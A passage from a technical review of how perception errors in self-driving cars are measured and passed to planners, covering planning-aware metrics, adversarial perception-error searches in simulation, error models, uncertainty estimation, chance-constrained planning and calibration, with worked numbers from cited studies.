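$$SDE_{\ell}=SD_{\ell}(B_{true})-SD_{\ell}(B_{detected})$$

The *support distance error* (SDE) is the larger of the two results, ignoring their signs. If the side of a parked van is 1.5 metres from the car's centre line and the detector puts it at 1.8 metres, the sideways error is −0.3 metres. The minus sign means that the car has less room than the detector reported. Dropping the sign makes this error count the same as reporting the van 0.3 metres too close, which is usually much safer.

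To test the measure, Deng and colleagues enlarged the outline of the recording car by 80 per cent and checked which objects overlapped it. The average IoU was 0.903 when an object's detected and real shapes both overlapped the outline and 0.904 when only one did, so IoU didn't distinguish the two cases. The average SDE was 11 centimetres in the first case and 16 in the second.

A version of average precision based on SDE counts a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 centimetres, and weights each object by $1/d^3$, where $d$ is its distance from the car. An object 5 metres away therefore counts 216 times as much as one 30 metres away. The new score changed some rankings. PointPillars, a simple detector, scored lower than the more sophisticated PV-RCNN on ordinary average precision (0.720 to 0.797) but slightly higher on the distance-weighted score (0.817 to 0.808).

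The rules also make assumptions. The weighting is the same in every direction, so missing a car behind counts as much as missing one the same distance ahead. Someone has to choose the 20 centimetres and the cube. The measure also needs a path, and by default it uses the one the recording car drove, which may differ from the path another planner would choose.

SDE also doesn't capture the speed error that killed the pedestrian in the earlier example. Deng and colleagues judge future risk by moving the detected outline forward using the object's true motion. The pedestrian's detected outline was correct, so her SDE would be zero at every future moment.

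### Planning-critical error

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* goes back to the planner's own costs and benefits. Let $a^{*}$ be the best action given the true belief $b$, and let $a$ be an alternative. In each possible state $s$, the best action has an advantage over the alternative of

$$g_a(s)=U(s,a^{*})-U(s,a)$$

where $U$ is the planner's utility, the negative of a cost. If perception supplies a different belief $\hat{b}$, the error is $e=\hat{b}-b$. It changes the average advantage by

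$$\langle e,g_a\rangle=\int e(s)\,g_a(s)\,ds$$

Li and Yang treat both functions as vectors, which lets them split the error into two parts at right angles:

$$e_{\parallel}=\frac{\langle e,g_a\rangle}{\langle g_a,g_a\rangle}\,g_a,\qquad e_{\perp}=e-e_{\parallel}$$

The part $e_{\perp}$ is *planning-invariant*. Its product with $g_a$ is zero, so it cannot affect the choice between the two actions, however large it is. The error's entire effect on the choice comes from $e_{\parallel}$, the *planning-critical* error.

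In the traffic cone example from the second section, driving on has an advantage of 5 over braking if the cone is outside the car's 2-metre strip and −5 if it is inside. Perception places the cone in a one-metre range inside the strip when it should place it in a one-metre range outside. The product $\langle e,g_a\rangle$ is −10, so the advantage of driving on falls from 5 to −5 and the car brakes. A third of the error, measured by its squared size, is planning-critical, and the rest has no effect on the choice between driving on and braking.

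In this formal sense, a planning-critical error doesn't always reverse the planner's choice. It may only narrow the gap between two actions, or even widen it in favour of the right one. Li and Yang score an error by the largest loss of advantage over all the candidate actions:

$$I=\min_a\langle e,g_a\rangle$$

This finds errors that PKL overlooks. In the missed-obstacle test from the second section, PKL and the distance-weighted SDE score rated a missed obstacle as worse the closer it was, even when the car was already too close to stop, while Li and Yang's score did not. Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes for which the measures gave conflicting results. Their judgements matched Li and Yang's score rather than NDS 82 per cent of the time, and rather than PKL 61 per cent of the time.

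Even this score doesn't directly measure harm. Under the earlier penalties of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking, if perception misses a real pedestrian, the advantage of braking falls from 999 to −1. If it detects one who isn't there, the advantage of carrying on falls from 1 to −999. Both errors score −1,000, but in the real scene the missed pedestrian adds a penalty of 999 and the false detection adds 1. The score does reflect how serious hitting the object would be, so falsely detecting a plastic bag would count for much less than falsely detecting a person, but it doesn't distinguish a collision from an unnecessary stop.

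Kaul and colleagues measure these two kinds of harm separately. One of their measures adds up the braking that false objects would require, and another records the hardest braking that a missed object would require. They calculate both from motion alone, so neither depends on a particular planner, but they have not yet validated the measures in closed-loop driving.

A score that uses a planner can also miss serious errors if the planner is flawed. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for jaywalking, so a score based on it might have rated mislabeling a pedestrian as almost harmless, because the correct label would have changed the plan little. Li and Yang recommend validating the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

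### Which scores predict driving?

Planner-based scores did worse in the best direct comparison, although the arguments for them are good. Schreier and colleagues put 16 versions of lidar detectors into the same driving system in CARLA and drove each one along 36 routes. The CARLA driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and broken rules. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

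| Score from recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between true-object and detected-object plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between the ends of those plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Weighting average precision by closeness to the car raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. The same weighting lowered its correlation with the driving score, probably because it gives higher scores to cautious systems that complete less of the route.

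The two planner-based measures in this test were plain distances between plans. Like PKL, they don't measure how much worse a change makes the plan. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself, SDE or Li and Yang's score. They used only one planner, and half of their detectors had received only half the training, which made some differences between detectors easy to pick up with any score. With 16 detectors, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.85 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

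Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work. The correlation with simulated collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for a version of NDS that also checks whether the detected box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the real one. They designed the metric with the highest correlation, so the result needs independent confirmation. But it suggests that a simple rule about the direction of an error can make a metric correlate much better with collision rate, without using a planner.

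mAP and NDS seem useful for telling a weak detector from a strong one, but they aren't necessarily reliable for finding the few dangerous errors a strong detector makes.

### High scores, failed plans

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for the highest-scoring sequence of perception errors that still made a planner crash. They called the results *adversarial perception errors*.

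The search starts by hiding one vehicle from the planner for a whole simulated drive. If this causes a collision, the search hides the vehicle for less and less time until it finds roughly the shortest period that still causes one. It then makes random changes, replacing missed detections with detections that have small errors in position and angle. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes. The search needs no access to the planner's code.

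To make the driving system robust before the attack, the team learned the typical errors of BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, and adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of those errors per scenario. The search still found a crash in all five scenarios. The table shows results from a search that penalised long gaps in detection as well as a low NDS.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | NDS |
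|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Turning right | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle in lane | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |

Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's real results. In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough for an attack to succeed. Lane following was the hardest to attack, perhaps because the car only had to adjust its speed.

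The errors made the plan unsafe because they clustered around the moments when the car was close to the other vehicle. In some runs, the detected position also shifted steadily in one direction, which pulled the tracker's estimate with it. An engineer can use such a pattern to fix the tracker or planner.

It is unclear how often this would happen on a road. The errors were fairly ordinary under the team's statistical model of BEVFusion, but small random changes to a successful attack usually stopped the crash. Each attack therefore works only within a small region of the possible errors, and nobody knows how many such regions there are. The 100 clean samples don't settle the question either, because a system that crashed in 3 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 without a crash. The simulation also included only cars, and they didn't react to the self-driving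 car.

Together with EMPERROR, the similar search described in the second section, these results mean that a high perception score can't rule out a crash.

### Perception error models

The statistical model of BEVFusion is an example of a *perception error model*. A simulator stores a list of every object's true position. The error model changes this list before the planner receives it, removing some objects and shifting others about as often as a real detector misses or misplaces them. Engineers can then test a planner against realistic errors without simulating every camera image and lidar point.

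Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small neural network as an error model, using BEVFusion's output. For each real object, it predicts whether the detector will find it and how far off the detected position will be. An error model can also change an object's identity, as Piazzoni and colleagues did with the jaywalker, so that the tracker treats an object it was already following as new.

The timing of errors matters more than their average rate. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a cyclist in 10 per cent of frames. The tracker deletes an object after one second without a detection, as it does in Sadeghi and colleagues' system. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten frames in a given second is

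$$0.1^{10}=0.0000000001$$

or one in ten billion. Now suppose the overall rate is the same, but a miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The chance becomes

$$0.1\times0.9^{9}\approx0.039$$

or about 4 per cent. Both detectors find the cyclist in 90 per cent of frames, so they could have the same mAP. A test with independent errors would almost never show the planner a deleted cyclist.

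If the position estimate in each frame has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the average over ten frames has an error of about 0.1 metres. If the same error lasts for all ten frames, averaging doesn't reduce it. If the error grows by 5 centimetres a frame, at ten frames a second, a stationary object appears to move at 0.5 m/s, which can change its forecast.

Even brief, independent misses can be harmful. Schreier and colleagues' system passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row. With a 10 per cent chance of a miss in each frame, about a third of new objects would be missed at least once in their first four frames, and the planner would learn about them late.

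An error model can also match a detector's average errors and still give misleading results. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, several models appeared to fit a detector's errors about equally well, but the planner behaved differently with each. Checking an error model therefore means comparing both its errors and the resulting plans with those from the real detector.

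### Replay and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test, which scores a planner on recorded data, has a related problem because the recording doesn't change in response to the path the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the proposed path, so a small mistake can put it somewhere the human driver never went.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the squared error in predicted driving actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving on more complex streets and found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had. They suggest one reason is that human drivers rarely get into trouble, so the average error on their driving data mostly measures uneventful driving. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain improved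 the correlation by over 13 per cent.

Newer open-loop scores check for collisions and progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. They compared the planners' rankings on the two tests using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

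| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

The distance result is in the expected direction, since a smaller distance is better, but it is too weak to distinguish from chance. The combined score does far better, but there are only eight planners, and they differ in their sensors and training data.

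The eight planners differed little on collision avoidance, all scoring between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which makes the low figure for collisions less alarming. The closed-loop driving score also mixes safety with progress. In one version of the benchmark, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50 and each slow-driving penalty multiplies it by 0.70, so two slow-driving penalties lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

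SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say that the benchmark version used for this comparison scores slow driving separately. SafeDrive may still have lost points by failing to finish routes.

*iPad* (2025) tested 20 training checkpoints of one end-to-end system and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests that this happens because replayed traffic can't react to the car. A real driver might brake to let the car merge, while a recorded one drives straight through it, so the replay counts a collision that probably wouldn't happen. The replay can also count a manoeuvre as safe because a recorded vehicle happens to leave room for it, even if the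 manoeuvre would startle a real driver.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends testing with at least one set of real recordings and one closed-loop simulation in which other road users react. To assess safety, researchers would also need to report collisions separately from progress, as Schreier and colleagues did. The test routes must also include the relevant situations. A closed-loop test could have caught the changed predictions behind Waymo's school-bus recall only if it included a stopped school bus.

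## Giving the planner the uncertainty

Perception software could pass its uncertainty on to the planner instead of discarding it at a threshold. This would require the detector to estimate its own error, the tracker and the prediction module to carry that estimate forward, and the planner to use it when choosing a path. Researchers have built each of these parts, and the example of the cyclist passing the parked van can show how they fit together.

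### From the detector to the forecast

Li and colleagues' lidar detector estimates two kinds of uncertainty for each box. It estimates epistemic uncertainty with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the network several times on the same lidar sweep with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. The variance of the resulting boxes measures the epistemic uncertainty, which is low when the boxes nearly coincide.

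For the aleatoric part, an extra output layer predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number that defines the box. Nobody can label the correct variance of a single box, so the network learns it indirectly, by minimising

$$L=\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one. A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network learns to give larger variances to the kinds of object it usually misplaces.

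The epistemic and aleatoric variances add. If the cyclist's sideways position has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.18 metres and an aleatoric one of 0.24 metres, the total variance is 0.09 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

Such estimates are informative. In Li and colleagues' tests, the uncertainty grew as vehicles got farther away or became partly hidden. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* describes a detector trained with the same kind of loss and tested on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The average error (one minus the overlap with the true box, seen from above) was 0.129 in the group of boxes with the lowest stated uncertainty and 0.488 in the group with the highest. For individual boxes, the correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.405, so the estimates are much better at describing groups of boxes than at identifying a single bad one.

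The tracker then combines each new detection with what it already has, often using a *Kalman filter*. The filter first moves the old estimate forward in time and increases its variance, because the object may have changed its motion. Then it mixes in the new detection $z$. If the predicted position $x$ has variance $P$ and the detection has variance $R$, the update is

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad x_{new}=x+K(z-x),\qquad P_{new}=(1-K)P$$

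If $P$ is 0.072 m² for the cyclist and $R$ is 0.09 m², then $K$ is 0.44 and the new variance is 0.04 m². The standard deviation is 0.2 metres, lower than for either the prediction or the detection. A full filter does the same calculation with matrices that cover position and velocity together, so it also produces a variance for the speed, even if no sensor measures speed.

The formula for the new variance doesn't contain the measurement $z$, so the variance shrinks by the same amount whether or not the detections agree. This shrinkage is correct only if the detections' errors are independent. If ten detections in a row share one error, the true standard deviation can be more than three times the filter's value. A tracker can therefore be overconfident even when the detector's own uncertainty estimates are accurate.

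The prediction module can use the class probabilities as well. If it receives only the label "bicycle", it forecasts a bicycle's path. If it receives all the probabilities, it can combine the forecasts for each class $c$:

$$p(\text{path})=\sum_c P(c)\,p(\text{path}\mid c)$$

The prediction network HAICU takes the class probabilities as an input and learns how to use them, without applying this formula explicitly. It extends an earlier network, Trajectron++, which receives each object's motion but not its class probabilities. Both networks output a *Gaussian mixture*, a set of possible paths, each with a probability and a covariance at every future moment. The cyclist's two possible paths, going straight past the van and swinging out, would both become less certain further into the future.

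### Limiting the probability of a collision

A planner with a chance constraint rejects any path whose collision probability is above a limit $\delta$. In the simplest case, the car passes a flat-sided object at a gap $d$, and the object's sideways position has a bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of contact is

$$P(\text{contact})=\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]$$

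where erf is the standard error function. Keeping this below $\delta$ is the same as requiring $d\geq z_\delta\,\sigma$, where $z_\delta$ comes from the bell curve. For a limit of one violation in 1,000, $z_\delta$ is 3.09. The cyclist's standard deviation is 0.2 metres, so the car has to leave 0.62 metres. A wall with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres would need only 0.15 metres.

Li and colleagues' planner makes this calculation for each of the car's four edges. An obstacle has to be on the inner side of all four edges to hit the car, so the smallest of the four probabilities is an upper limit on the collision probability. The planner adds these limits over all obstacles and rejects a point on the path if the total exceeds 5 per cent.

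That limit applies to each point on a path separately. In the hardest of Li and colleagues' tests, the average path had about 30 points, with an average risk of 0.8 per cent each. These risks add up to 24 per cent, but the risk for the whole path is lower because the same detection error affects neighbouring points. It could be between about 2.4 per cent, the risk at the worst point, and 24 per cent.

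Shah and colleagues' planner instead draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, and keeps the car out of any space the vehicle could occupy if its centre were in that ellipse. This region is larger than necessary because the ellipse also covers cases where the vehicle is farther from the car than estimated, although they describe it as the smallest region that gives the guarantee. For a probability of 99.9 per cent, the ellipse extends 3.72 standard deviations from its centre. The margin in the example would grow from 0.62 to 0.74 metres, and the actual chance of contact with a flat side would be about one in 10,000.

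The planner also applies its limit to each forecast path separately, regardless of probability, so it leaves the same room for the cyclist to swing out whether the chance of that is 3 per cent or 97 per cent. This doesn't stop the car, because only the first control command has to suit every forecast. Later commands can differ, on the assumption that it will soon be clear which forecast was right. The result is a rough version of what the POMDP planner did when it slowed down to look behind the van.

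### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

The 0.62-metre margin is right only if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres. If it is 0.4 metres, the margin covers only 1.55 standard deviations, and the car violates the limit about 6 per cent of the time. The table shows how fast the violation rate rises, for this limit and for the 5 per cent limit that Li and colleagues used.

| True standard deviation | Violations with a 0.62 m margin (limit 0.1%) | Violations with a 0.33 m margin (limit 5%) |
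|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.25 m | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.30 m | 2.0% | 14% |
| 0.40 m | 6.1% | 21% |

Doubling the true error multiplies the violations by about 60 under the strict limit and by 4 under the lenient one, so a stricter limit depends more on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Overestimating the uncertainty is less dangerous. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the car leaves twice as much room as it needs.

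The bell curve is also an assumption, and detection errors can have outliers, for example when the detector merges the cyclist with the van. If the planner had only the standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and no information about the shape of the error distribution, it would need a margin of 31.6 standard deviations to guarantee at most one violation in 1,000. That is 6.3 metres, nearly two traffic lanes. Engineers could check the tail directly, but even if they saw no violations, they would need about 3,000 independent cases to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

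Researchers usually check calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort $n$ outputs into $M$ groups by stated confidence, then calculate

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m)-\text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of outputs in group $m$, conf is their average confidence and acc is the share that are correct. Suppose a detector labels 800 objects with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 90 per cent right, and labels another 200 with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 70 per cent right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

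The stated uncertainty about a position is accurate if a range that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time does so, and the same holds at every other level. Shah and colleagues measure the average gap between the expected and observed percentages across these levels.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector safe for a planner to use. Suppose that for 5 per cent of objects the software estimates a 0.01 per cent chance of a collision when the true chance is 1 per cent. With the earlier braking threshold of 0.1 per cent, the planner won't brake when it should, yet this hundredfold error adds only 0.0005 to the ECE. A detector can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 10 per cent of the objects in a test are pedestrians, a detector can achieve a perfect ECE by giving every object a 10 per cent chance of being one.

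Li and colleagues didn't measure calibration. They note that public datasets contain no true values for uncertainty, but calibration can be tested without them by using the true positions of many objects, which datasets such as KITTI have.

### Tests of complete systems

Li and colleagues tested their planner in the CARLA simulator on crossing several lanes of dense traffic and on turning left at a junction without signals. They compared it with two similar planners, one that uses the same uncertainty for every obstacle and one that treats every box as exact. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials at the first and hardest moment of the lane-crossing test.

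| Uncertainty used by the planner | Trials with a collision-free path | Average collision risk per point | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each object | 94% | 0.80% | 39.3 m |
| Fixed | 100% | 0.12% | 47.2 m |
| None | 79% | 1.49% | 36.9 m |

Using either kind of uncertainty was clearly safer than using none. At the three later moments, the planner without uncertainty found a collision-free path in 80 to 90 per cent of trials, and the two that used it did so in at least 93 per cent. The differences were smaller in the left turn, where the planner without uncertainty succeeded in 93 to 94 per cent of trials and the others in 97 to 98 per cent.

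The case for estimating uncertainty separately for each object is weaker. Per-object estimates gave shorter paths than the fixed setting and a higher reported rate of reaching the goal at the hardest moment (53 per cent against 24), but also more collisions. Li and colleagues tested only one fixed setting, and a smaller fixed margin might have produced the same compromise without any estimate from the detector. The goal-reaching figures are also hard to interpret. For the planner without uncertainty, the reported rate of collision-free paths to the goal (83 per cent) is higher than the rate of collision-free paths of any kind (79 per cent), so the two percentages can't be shares of the same trials.

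Before planning, the software deletes detections whose class is too uncertain, on the grounds that they are probably false alarms. This step works against the system's purpose, and it could easily remove the detection of a person pushing a bicycle. The tests would not have revealed this problem because the detector looks only for vehicles.

In February 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about an object's class improves driving. A 2024 open-loop study by several of the same researchers had found that better predictions led to similar plans. The consequences of a poor plan can't build up in an open-loop test, so the new study used closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, where other road users reacted to the car.

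The same planner received forecasts from HAICU, from Trajectron++, or from a simple rule that every object keeps its current velocity. The table gives the overall score for 3-second and 8-second forecasts, with more detail for the 8-second forecasts. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver, and time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current speed.

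| Forecasts | Score, 3 s | Score, 8 s | Progress, 8 s | Jerk, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.18 m/s³ | 2.5 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.48 m/s³ | 1.2 s |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.17 m/s³ | 1.7 s |

HAICU clearly beat Trajectron++ over 8 seconds. Its lead over the constant-velocity rule is not much larger than the statistical error.

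Class uncertainty probably doesn't explain the result, because nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities. Shah and colleagues trained both networks on another dataset that has them, but HAICU ran in the nuPlan tests without these probabilities, the one input that distinguishes it from the other network. It may have learned something useful from them during training, but the experiment can't show what passing on class uncertainty does while the car is driving.

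Calibration doesn't explain the result well either. On nuPlan, HAICU's calibration error was 0.19 for 3-second forecasts, slightly worse than Trajectron++'s 0.17, and both had an error of 0.13 for 8-second forecasts. Shah and colleagues base their claim of better calibration on two other measures. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is but not whether that spread is right. The other is negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast for giving the true path a low probability. Over 8 seconds, it was 1.95 for HAICU, 3.29 for Trajectron++ and 1,720 for the constant-velocity rule. The evidence that good distributions produce good driving is weak, because there were only three sets of forecasts and the constant-velocity rule finished second despite having the worst distribution.

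### Does uncertainty make a car timid?

The main objection to giving the planner the uncertainty is that a car that allows for everything it is unsure about will drive too slowly, brake too often or stop altogether. Shah and colleagues tested this by multiplying the forecast variances by factors from one quarter to five before passing them to the planner.

With HAICU's forecasts, dividing the variances by three raised progress from 0.60 to 0.68 and the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77, but cut the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. Multiplying the variances by five lowered the score to 0.64 and left progress almost unchanged at 0.58. The original forecasts were apparently a little too cautious, though the extra progress came with smaller safety margins. The statistical errors are large (about 0.1 for progress and 0.7 seconds for time to collision), so the direction of these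 changes is more believable than their size. With Trajectron++, progress and time to collision followed no clear pattern.

Uncertainty estimates can also help a car avoid needless caution by showing the planner which obstacles it can probably ignore. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) studied cars that brake for nonexistent objects. They trained two networks in CARLA to imitate a rule-based driver, using overhead maps of the surroundings. One network learned from accurate maps, and the other from maps that sometimes contained false objects and gave the detector's confidence in each occupied cell. The false objects usually had low confidence and lasted two or three frames.

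| Network and input | Average speed | Average jerk | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores, accurate map | 4.2 m/s | 20.5 m/s³ | 0% |
| No confidence scores, false objects included | 3.2 m/s | 24.1 m/s³ | 0% |
| No confidence scores, low-confidence objects deleted | 4.0 m/s | 20.6 m/s³ | 5% |
| Confidence scores, false objects included | 4.2 m/s | 20.4 m/s³ | 5% |

False objects made the first network about a quarter slower and its ride rougher. The second network, which received confidence scores, showed neither effect, but an ordinary threshold removed nearly all of both too. The second network was still 0.2 m/s faster than the first with the threshold, but this may not be due to the scores at all, because only the second network had seen false objects in training. With either remedy, the car also had collisions that the slower car had avoided. Bühler and colleagues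 assumed that perception reports every real object with some confidence, so the method can't help when a cyclist is missing from the map.

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* tested agents whose map of the road omitted some vehicles for short periods. Each agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road in CARLA as fast as possible, behind two vehicles that braked from time to time, and could only accelerate or brake. One agent was trained with a signal identifying the kind of error present, and another was trained on the same faulty map without the signal. An agent trained only on correct maps always crashed when the vehicle in front disappeared from its map.

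The paper concludes that the informed agent generally finishes faster, but its appendix gives less favourable figures for the test that, like training, mixed correct and faulty maps.

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time steps spent braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the vehicle in front | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a run | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
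| Average distance covered | 133 m | 116 m |
| Runs completed | 58% | 33% |

The informed agent drove more boldly and completed far fewer runs. Its runs were shorter partly because more of them ended early. Runs timed out only after 7,500 steps, so most of the additional failures were probably collisions.

The informed agent also collected 16 per cent less reward on average in this test, although the difference was within the variation between runs. More information can't make the best possible driving worse, because an agent could always ignore the signal. So if the drop is real, the agent hadn't learned to use the signal well, even though the signal was perfect.

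Information about uncertainty in its perception lets a car be cautious selectively. Without it, the car has to drive cautiously all the time or crash more often. In these experiments, most of the benefit was higher speed, and some safety was lost, so the results don't support the simple claim that uncertainty makes cars timid. Developers could test the information's safety value better by keeping speed constant and measuring how many collisions it prevents.

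### Which uncertainty matters

Most uncertainty about a street makes no difference to the plan. If the car is going to stop at a red light, it doesn't matter whether the object on the far pavement is a pedestrian or a bin. Uncertainty is *decision-relevant* if resolving it could change what the car does. Decision theorists measure this with the *value of information*, the difference between the expected cost of choosing now and the expected cost of choosing after learning the true state:

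$$\text{VOI}=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\bigl[\min_a C(s,a)\bigr]$$

The earlier braking example, with penalties of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking, gives these values:

| Collision probability if the car carries on | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with full knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Carry on | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
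| 0.1% | Either | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 10% | Brake | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | Brake | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | Brake | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The software is most uncertain when it puts the chance that something will happen at 50 per cent, but the planner should brake at that probability anyway, so a better estimate would only prevent some unnecessary stops. A better estimate is most useful when the software puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. A system that rechecks the objects it is most uncertain about will therefore often check the wrong ones.

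*Not All Uncertainty Matters*, from October 2026, applies this idea to a car that can ask for help. A small detector on board handles ordinary driving, and a large vision-language model on a remote server can identify unfamiliar objects, but slowly and at a cost. To decide when to call the server, the system runs its planner on several simulated versions of the current scene. The baseline version $\mathcal{C}_{base}$ enlarges each obstacle to allow for the uncertainty in its position. In every other version $\mathcal{C}(\xi)$, the obstacles are in one set of plausible positions $\xi$. If $J$ is the cost of the best plan for a scene, the *expected planning gain* is

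$$\text{EPG}=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{J(\mathcal{C}_{base})-J(\mathcal{C}(\xi))}{J(\mathcal{C}_{base})}\right]$$

If the best plan has a cost of 50 in the baseline, 30 in half of the simulated versions and 50 in the rest, the expected gain is 20 per cent. The car calls the server only if this gain outweighs the cost and delay of the call and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

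The first test in CARLA was a 110-metre course with seven vehicles and four objects that the small detector had not learned. The car's average time over ten runs was 22.4 seconds, compared with 24.1 seconds when it called the server every five seconds and 25.9 seconds when it never called. It made two calls, rather than the four it made on the fixed schedule.

The advantage depended on how difficult the course was. In 30 randomised runs per setting, the method was up to 0.8 seconds slower than the fixed schedule when there was one unfamiliar object or none. With two, it was 2.2 seconds faster and completed over 6 per cent more runs. These times cover only successful runs. The largest gain came at a junction with a slow, unfamiliar truck. On the fixed schedule, the car followed the truck to the end and took 23.4 seconds. With the new method, it called the server in time to overtake and took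 17.3 seconds. Without the server, the car never got through, because it left so much room around the unfamiliar objects that its planner could not find a path.

These are mostly gains in efficiency because the formula's baseline is already the cautious scene. The gain measures how much caution the car could safely drop with better information, not the danger of an obstacle that the car has failed to allow for. The simulated versions also never add an object, so the expected gain from looking for a missed cyclist would be zero.

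The check before the simulation, which flags low-confidence detections, can also miss unfamiliar objects. On object types that the researchers had not used for training or for setting the threshold, it flagged 61 per cent of the detections. The detector gave the other 39 per cent a high confidence score, so the planner had no stated uncertainty about what those objects were.

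## Errors made with high confidence

A planner can allow for uncertainty only if the perception software reports it. In a *confident error*, the software assigns a high probability to something false, for example that a lane is empty when someone is standing in it. The planner then receives the same object list as it would if the lane were empty, so even a planner designed to handle uncertainty will drive on.

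### Why there may be no warning

A detector reports no confidence score for an object it misses. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, lays a grid over the road and scores each cell by how likely it is to contain the centre of an object. It creates a box only where the score peaks, and every later estimate, such as a class probability or a variance, is attached to a box. If the cells around a cyclist score 0.02, the same as the empty road nearby, the detector creates no box, so the planner receives no uncertainty estimate for that spot.

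*TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for lidar detectors, calls such misses silent and notes that they can happen while the detector otherwise seems to work well. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows an example from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, in which a lidar-only detector missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that wasn't there. A planner using those detections would receive a score for the nonexistent bicycle but no information about the two people.

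Objects that do get a box can still get a misleading class. Many networks turn raw scores $z_k$ into class probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a network has learned only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and a horse walks onto the road. If the raw scores are 6, 1 and 0, the network labels the horse a car with a probability of 0.99. Raw scores of −4, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The planner therefore receives the same 0.99 whether the horse looked a lot like a car or only more like a car than like a pedestrian or cyclist.

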